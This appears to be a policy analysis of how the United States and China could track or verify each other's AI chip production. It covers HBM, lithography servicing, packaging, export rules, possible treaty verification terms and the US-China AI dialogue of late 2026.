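A lithography scanner needs spare parts and repairs long after delivery, and the company that provides them can learn where the machine is and roughly how heavily it is used. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML equipment, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a sudden end to servicing would reduce their production capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that China makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines.

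If ASML's engineers left, Chinese fabs would probably turn to local technicians and secondhand parts. According to the AI Futures Project, China has reportedly already built an extreme-ultraviolet prototype this way, with parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers. Chains of intermediary companies hid the buyer, so dependence on foreign parts doesn't guarantee a useful record.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that a fab spreads on each wafer before printing, may be a better guide to output. A fab uses some for every exposure and can't store it for years, so its purchases should rise and fall with production. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used with immersion scanners, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese sellers could therefore still have evidence of how busy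 a plant was after it stopped buying foreign scanners, but not of whether it was making Ascends or phone processors.

### Memory

The loss of visibility will probably come soonest in memory. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, project that CXMT will expand HBM much faster than its other production:

| End of year | All CXMT wafer starts per month | Wafer starts for HBM |
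|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

CXMT's application to list its shares in Shanghai has made the company much easier to study. Its filings give revenue, profit and ownership, and show that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. But the prospectus never mentions HBM, as Wang and colleagues point out, and none of the 29.5 billion yuan CXMT wants to raise is assigned to an HBM project. Analysts therefore can't tell from these documents how many HBM stacks CXMT makes.

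Even an accurate figure for CXMT's total capacity would leave a large error in estimates of its HBM output. Moving another 5% of its 2028 capacity into HBM would add 25,000 wafers a month and raise HBM wafer starts by a quarter. Output also depends on yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies pass testing and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%. If the overall yield rose to 35%, the same wafers would produce 40% more stacks. An analyst who missed both changes would underestimate HBM output by more than 40%.

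### Packaging tools and design software

Packaging tools are an exception to the trend toward Chinese suppliers. Chinese toolmakers lost world market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment in 2025, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. American export controls don't explicitly cover many of these tools, so Chinese packaging companies can keep buying them abroad.

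Epoch AI uses the sales of Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, to follow Huawei's long-term plan to stack logic dies on top of one another. Stacking them requires machines that join copper pads directly without solder. Besi makes such machines, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But EV Group, an Austrian company that makes another machine Huawei would need, is private and publishes no accounts. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026, so even Besi's sales figures may become less useful.

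Huawei plans to use stacked logic in its phone chips first and in Ascends from 2030. An Ascend with two layers of logic could need twice as many dies as a single-layer one of the same size, so analysts would have to know which chips were stacked before they could convert wafer counts into chip counts.

Design software remains one of China's main weaknesses. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, Chinese industry leaders in February 2026 named it, along with silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, as an area where Washington has tried to contain China. American companies dominate the market, though Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean offer alternatives for some of the work. A software license can show that a company is designing a chip, but not how many chips it will make. Losing these license records would therefore make new designers harder to find but would do little harm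 to a production count.

### Larger output, larger errors

Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make the equivalent of just under 1 million H100s in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Its much rougher scenario for 2030 gives 12 million to 18 million. That scenario assumes Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, but some estimates put the country's total at 1.4 million wafers a month. Even in the 2030 scenario, Huawei's output would be about one-seventh of Nvidia's 2028 output.

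The same percentage error therefore conceals far more computing power as production grows:

| Year | Huawei's output from Chinese HBM (H100e) | A 50% error (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 2028 | About 1 million | 500,000 |
| 2030, optimistic scenario | 12–18 million | 6–9 million |

The 2026 figure leaves out most of Huawei's current output, which uses foreign HBM or slower Chinese memory. Smuggling or more chips with slower memory would raise the later figures too. Peddie reports that in September Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. This could also change the mix that Epoch assumed.

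Nvidia's growth would at first make the problem worse for Beijing. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so a 5% error would be about 5 million, ten times the 50% error for Huawei. By 2030, the error for Huawei could be the larger one. If Huawei made 15 million H100e, a 50% error would be 7.5 million, and Nvidia would have to make 150 million for a 5% error to be as large.

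Memory may also become a poorer guide to Huawei's output. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. As memory becomes easier to get, wafers or packaging could limit Huawei's output instead. A maximum estimated from memory would then be too high, and China could hide more chips without exceeding it.

### Production moves to the United States

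TSMC's first fab in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month at the site. If all of them carried Blackwell dies, with 65 dies to a wafer, an assumed yield of 60% and two dies to a chip, they would be enough for about 4.7 million chips a year. Actual Blackwell output is lower because Apple and AMD also use the plant. TSMC's accounts show the Arizona subsidiary's profit or loss, but not how many wafers it makes for each customer.

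Some wafer production has moved to Arizona, but nearly all advanced packaging still takes place in Taiwan, so a die made in Arizona usually has to be shipped there before it can go into a server. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. The packaging company Amkor is building another plant nearby and plans to start production in 2028.

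Memory makers announced similar plans in 2024 and 2025. Micron expects its first new Idaho fab to begin producing wafers in 2027 and wants to package HBM in the United States. SK Hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028. The plant would still need memory dies from South Korea, and those imports would continue to appear in trade records.

These plants would give Washington a little more information about chips it can already count fairly well. The Commerce Department can use the Defense Production Act to make companies in the United States answer questions about their production, so the department would depend less on Taiwanese records. Knowing how many chips leave an Arizona packaging plant would also help American officials check Nvidia's sales figures.

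American onshoring would reduce some of Beijing's visibility into US chip production. Today a die made in Arizona crosses at least two borders before it reaches an American data center, and customs officers record its value each time. If it were also packaged in Arizona, it might not cross any. Nvidia would still publish its revenue and TSMC its total sales, but Beijing would have fewer foreign records to compare with them.

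Under a future treaty, however, American plants would be easier to open to Chinese inspectors, because Washington could admit them to Arizona without asking Taiwan. Onshoring would therefore give Beijing less information before an agreement but a better chance of getting it afterward. Taiwan would still matter, since TSMC expects only about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once it finishes the planned fabs there.

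### What export rules do to the record

A licensed sale leaves an application, a license and a delivery record. A ban ends this paper trail and gives buyers and sellers a reason to hide any trade that continues. Wang and colleagues report that some intermediaries now send HBM to China inside partly assembled modules, and that Chinese companies remove the memory and put it on their own chips. An official might have a customs record for the module without knowing that its memory ended up on an AI chip.

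The HBM ban has also helped replace Samsung's well-documented sales with production that CXMT doesn't report and outsiders can't easily count. CXMT has little commercial reason to make HBM, because ordinary memory currently earns it more and yields over three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to change that, partly because Chinese chip designers can't legally buy enough HBM abroad.

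This is not enough reason to lift the ban. If legal memory let Huawei make five times as many chips, a 10% error in the new total would hide as many chips as a 50% error in the old one. Washington's estimate would have a much smaller percentage error, but China would have a much larger stock of chips. Supporters of export controls would reasonably consider that a bad trade.

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would extend the restrictions to tools and repairs by directing American officials to ask allied governments to deny licenses for equipment and servicing at covered facilities. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls, Tom's Hardware reports. In July the bill was set to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Washington was also preparing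 to press the Dutch government for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

Such a ban would slow Chinese production, but officials would lose advance notice of its growth. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that ASML planned to start shipping some scanners to China in the fall, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). From published records, nobody could give a similar warning about Aishengna. Import records from the months before a ban are also misleading, because Chinese companies have rushed to order years' worth of equipment before new controls took effect, as Patel and colleagues found. The records show when the tools arrived but not when a fab began using them.

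The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers could either create records or encourage concealment. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says it wants to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power to get around limits on chip shipments.

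A data center operator now has to find out who its customers are, and who owns them, to decide whether it needs a license. This information could improve on ChinaTalk's rough estimate of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule also adds license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying American companies can avoid the requirement in those five countries, but the exporter has to report the transactions.

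If the government approves many license applications, they would show which Chinese companies use which data centers. If it refuses nearly all, some customers may rent through front companies or move their headquarters abroad, and others may switch to Huawei chips. American officials would then know less about the computing power Chinese companies still had.

The rule also tightens checks on foundries and packaging companies that handle chips for designers the US government has not approved. According to Morrison Foerster, these manufacturers now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. This could help prevent another case like TSMC's production of dies for Huawei.

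### Who could see what in 2030

Three scenarios show how these changes might combine. In the first, China still buys foreign scanners, parts and photoresist, and Taiwan still packages most American-designed chips. In the second, allied governments have ended sales and servicing, Chinese suppliers that publish little have replaced foreign ones, and the United States packages most of its own chips. In the third, the United States also packages most of its own chips, but Chinese companies can buy some foreign tools and chips, and rent other chips abroad, under licenses that require reports.

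A mixture of the first two looks most likely. China will probably make much of its own HBM by 2030 but still need foreign lithography. A ban could end the foreign records before Chinese scanners are ready.

| | Today | 2030: dependence continues | 2030: separate supply chains | 2030: licensed trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's view of Chinese production | Rough ceilings from foreign memory, tools and wafers | Records of tools and photoresist, but few of memory | Mostly satellites, teardowns and intelligence | Records of licensed tools, but few of memory |
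| Washington's view of foreign chips that China uses | Good for legal purchases, poor for smuggled and rented chips | Little change | Few legal purchases; the rest mostly hidden | Good for licensed purchases and rentals, poor for the rest |
| Washington's view of American-designed production | Good, with help from Taiwanese records | Little change | Better, with more plants under American law | Better, with more plants under American law |
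| Beijing's view of American-designed production | Company accounts and trade records it can't fully verify | Little change | Company accounts, with fewer trade records to check them | Company accounts and some license terms, with fewer trade records |

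## Terms that might make an unequal exchange acceptable

Visibility stays unequal in all three scenarios for 2030, so a mutual count would need terms that compensate the side that gives up more or learns less. Negotiators could adjust how often each side inspects, what it declares first, which chips it counts and what it gets in return. Most of these ideas come from older arms control treaties, and only some have appeared in proposals for AI.

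### Inspection quotas and declarations

Equal inspection quotas look fair and are simple to write down. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe instead scaled quotas to the number of units and sites each country had, so larger armies had to accept more inspections.

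Equal quotas for chip inspections would help Washington more than Beijing. Suppose each side labels 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips a year as something else, and the other side's inspectors open random shipments from its packaging plants. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, the mislabeled chips would be 11% of Huawei's output and 0.4% of Nvidia's. With 20 checks a year, American inspectors would have a 91% chance of opening at least one false shipment, and Chinese inspectors would have an 8% chance. Chinese inspectors would need about 550 checks a year to reach 91%.

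Washington would dislike accepting 27 times as many checks as it could make, though automatic scanners could do much of the checking. Beijing might also settle for fewer checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about monitoring data centers, borrows a rule from cryptography. By that rule, a government that wants to stay undetected has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With an 8% chance of detection, the loss would have to be at least 12 times the gain. Under either kind of quota, a cheater could avoid the checks by shipping from a plant it had never declared.

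A declaration could begin with a national total and add detail later. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their treaty that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. China would give up little at first, because it already publishes a total for AI computing power, while the United States would have to compile one. Neither side could check the other's total yet, but a later list of sites would have to add up to it. A government that left out 300,000 H100e at the start would have to keep hiding them or admit the omission. The main risk for Washington is that the process stops after the first stage.

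The working draft on data centers suggests a way to make early declarations more binding. The owner of a data center would give its rival only hashes, short codes calculated from the site's records. A record altered afterward would no longer match its code, and the rival couldn't work out the record from the code. Later the rival could demand a check of a random sample. A government could file its register of plants and data centers the same way, then each year open 5% of the entries, chosen by the other side. It couldn't rewrite an entry just before an inspection without being caught, but it could still leave a site out of the register, because the hashes cover only listed sites.

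Counting only new production above a threshold would avoid the hardest part of the opening declaration, because China would not have to reveal its smuggled chips and the United States would not have to list every data center. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e inside China, which would be enough for 18 secret clusters of 100,000 each.

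This term would also give either country a reason to stockpile chips before counting began, as Chinese buyers did with Samsung's memory before the export controls. Once counting began, a company could split production among plants small enough to fall below the threshold.

### Margins, data holders and satellites

A treaty could also allow for a wider error on one side and give that side a lower ceiling:

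Declared ceiling = largest stock the other side will tolerate ÷ (1 + margin of error)

Suppose each government would tolerate a rival stock of 1.5 million H100e. If the true American stock could exceed the declared one by 5% without detection, the US would have to accept a ceiling of 1.43 million on its declared stock. If the margin for China were 50%, its ceiling would be 1 million. China could raise that ceiling by opening its plants to inspectors. If inspections cut the margin to 20%, the ceiling would rise by 250,000 H100e, to 1.25 million.

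Nobody seems to have proposed such terms for chips in detail. The closest precedent is the 1991 START treaty, which counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, however many it actually carried. A chip treaty could similarly assume that every plant runs at full capacity until inspectors confirm a lower figure. The two governments would argue about the margins, because Washington could exaggerate its uncertainty to limit China more tightly. Beijing might accept the lower number in exchange for nearly equal ceilings, which would require the United States to give up most of its chips. If the ceilings were proportional to current stocks, the United States would need the stricter margin, because its stock is so much larger.

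A neutral body could hold plant records and tell the governments only when the totals didn't match. Neither side would see the other's yields or suppliers, so Washington wouldn't get a list of companies to sanction and Beijing wouldn't learn TSMC's methods. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body with a division for chip tracking, but it would be less independent, because the United States and China could each veto its decisions. It would also share information about declared training runs with both. Surprise inspections would need approval from a council that works by consensus. Read alone, the article setting out this rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites.

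A plant could deceive a neutral body with false records that agree with one another, and both countries' intelligence agencies would try to recruit the body's staff. False alarms would be a problem even if everyone were honest. If 20 plants reported monthly and 1% of reports contained an innocent mismatch, the body would announce two or three discrepancies a year. The working draft warns that an agreement will collapse if the parties treat every technical fault as a violation, and that cheaters will exploit a system that excuses every fault. It recommends agreeing in advance on steps for disclosing progressively more information until investigators can tell whether a mismatch came from error or malice. A plant would therefore eventually have to reveal some of its secrets.

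A smaller concession would be for each government to pledge not to hide data centers from satellites, either by jamming the other's satellites or by building new covers over cooling equipment. Both would learn more about data centers but almost nothing about chip production. American builders might have trouble complying, because standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside. Either side could also claim a commercial reason for an enclosed design.

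The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines national technical means to include cyber and signals collection as well as satellites. This definition is much broader than what the 1972 agreements protected. China would probably refuse any pledge that could require it to leave its networks open to American hackers.

### Openness in return for export relief

China could open its production records in return for chips, spare parts or repairs. American policy could shift towards allowing such a trade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, presents a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of chip controls, and describes a middle path as more likely.

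Offering more H200s may not do much to persuade Beijing. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes the small number of Chinese orders to China's effort to build its own supply. Beijing would probably value continued servicing of ASML's scanners more, since the plants that make China's own chips depend on them.

China could cheat by accepting the parts and falsifying the records. The United States could use the records to find a memory supplier, sanction it, and claim that it had identified the company from a teardown. China could verify a freeze on new sanctions against every company named in the records, because the United States publishes its sanctions lists, but it could not verify a promise not to use the records for sanctions. Under a freeze, China might name companies just to protect them, and Congress could pass sanctions that a president had promised not to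 impose.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling chips while preserving a fixed American advantage in computing power. It would peg the quality of exports to the performance of China's own chips, which outsiders can learn from a teardown. But it says quantity matters too, and keeping a fixed ratio would require a count of Chinese production.

Such a count would give China a reason to understate its output. Suppose Washington capped China's total supply, domestic and imported, at 2.3 million H100e a year, a tenth of Nvidia's estimated 2026 output. If China made 880,000 and declared them all, it could import 1.42 million. If it declared only 600,000, it could import 1.7 million and keep the hidden 280,000 as well.

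In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein put more weight on pressure. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

### One package, as an illustration

The package below is invented to show how these terms might fit together. It would count chips without yet limiting them.

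| Term | United States and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Opening total | Declared to the nearest 100,000 H100e | The same, without saying how it obtained foreign chips |
| Register of plants and sites | Hashed; China picks 5% of entries to open each year | Hashed; the United States picks 5% |
| New chips | A neutral body counts them at packaging plants, including those in Taiwan | The same body counts them at packaging plants |
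| Mismatch that triggers a report | 25,000 H100e a year, 0.1% of Nvidia's 2026 output | 25,000 H100e a year, 2.8% of Huawei's 2026 output |
| Random shipment checks | About 550 a year | 20 a year |
| Compensation | Allies keep supplying parts, repairs and photoresist to counted plants | Monthly production records go to the neutral body |
| Satellites | No new covers over cooling equipment | The same |

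The mismatch rule sets the same threshold in H100e for both countries, which addresses Beijing's complaint that a percentage threshold would allow the United States a larger discrepancy because its total is larger. At declared plants, each side could hide at most about 75,000 H100e over three years without triggering a report. That amount is small compared with the likely errors in outside estimates of either country's output.

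The opening totals would be much less certain. If China declared 10% less than a real stock of 1.8 million H100e, it would hide 180,000, more than twice what the mismatch rule would allow over three years. If the United States had 20 million and omitted 1%, it would hide 200,000. The random openings might show that a listed site held too many chips, but intelligence agencies would have to find any site missing from the register.

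American officials would probably object to allowing supplies that keep SMIC running in return for production numbers. Some members of Congress want to cut off those supplies. The package would also excuse Chinese companies that had bought smuggled chips and subject American-designed chips to far more checks. Nvidia's production data have also become more sensitive. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

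Beijing would worry that Washington could cancel the supplies, while China could never take back what it had disclosed. Exchanging monthly records for monthly supplies would reduce this risk but not remove it. Washington would keep some leverage if the records stopped, because fabs need regular deliveries of photoresist. Chinese negotiators might still ask why they should disclose anything before the United States had agreed to limit its much larger output. They would also have to accept a neutral body that dealt directly with Taiwan.

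A later agreement could add ceilings, which would give Beijing more than information. A hidden packaging line would then matter more, so Washington would want better evidence about undeclared plants.

### How much checking a deal would need

Some supporters of a modest deal think intelligence agencies could provide enough evidence without inspectors. Their case is strongest if the deal sets high limits, so that a government gains little by hiding a few chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification for large-scale AI use. A government may be able to gather intelligence without the other side's permission. But they call its effectiveness unclear, and third parties would struggle to check what an agency claimed. They regard satellite images and public information as less reliable supplements.

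Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips, because current technology can't verify how people use chips in an unknown location. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, amodo argues that the two countries need verification technology before they can slow AI development together. amodo also reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI.

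Researchers from both countries have also started working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say these methods differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as talks with governments and industry. Much of this work concerns how chips are used, so it would not by itself establish how many SMIC had made.

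The most determined skeptics doubt that any count of Chinese chips could be trusted. They can point out that Beijing could have its companies falsify their records to match the number it declares. Inspectors could weaken this argument by checking declared plants, but they could never prove that no other plant existed. An American official who accepted the argument would rely on keeping a technological lead. AsiaOne reports that Bessent recommended such a lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, though he was not discussing a chip count.

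Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also assumes that the two countries distrust each other but thinks a pact could work with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was constrained. A chip count might provide some of that confidence, but only if the pact limited something that depended on the number of chips.

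Other specialists prefer cooperation that needs no count. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel," in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns. For example, American experts could show Chinese experts how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen. Sheehan would even share a technique that made a rival's models 25% safer and 2% more capable. He regards binding agreements as a bonus and admits that this approach may not be enough.

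MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Neither president made this policy depend on the other's compliance, so neither needed to verify that the other complied. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast their approach with that of Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

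Sheehan opposes offering China better access to chips in return for safety measures, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Sheehan argues that a government will not make real progress on safety as a half-hearted concession. This objection applies less to a count, because inspectors can check a number even if China supplies it reluctantly. McGuire would also keep export controls out of the safety talks, so people who disagree on other points oppose this bargain.

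### US-China talks in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Earlier US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, had gone poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The two teams discussed AI again during economic consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at the Washington summit, the two governments formally established the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and promised one in November, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater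 Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

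When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls "strategic stability." Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned a separate session of the AI dialogue.

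No public statement from either government appears to mention a chip count, an exchange of production data or inspections of chip plants. Chips have come up mainly as a disputed trade issue. The US Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on overseas data centers three days before the leaders met.

The official talks are closest to the recommendations of Sheehan and of MacCarthy and Schonander, because an agenda of testing methods and incident reports needs no count. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July that even this limited dialogue could run into trouble over access and verification. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety and urges both governments to move quickly.

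The tariff truce between the two countries runs until January 10, 2027, Ng reports, so trade may take up most of the leaders' December meeting in Miami.
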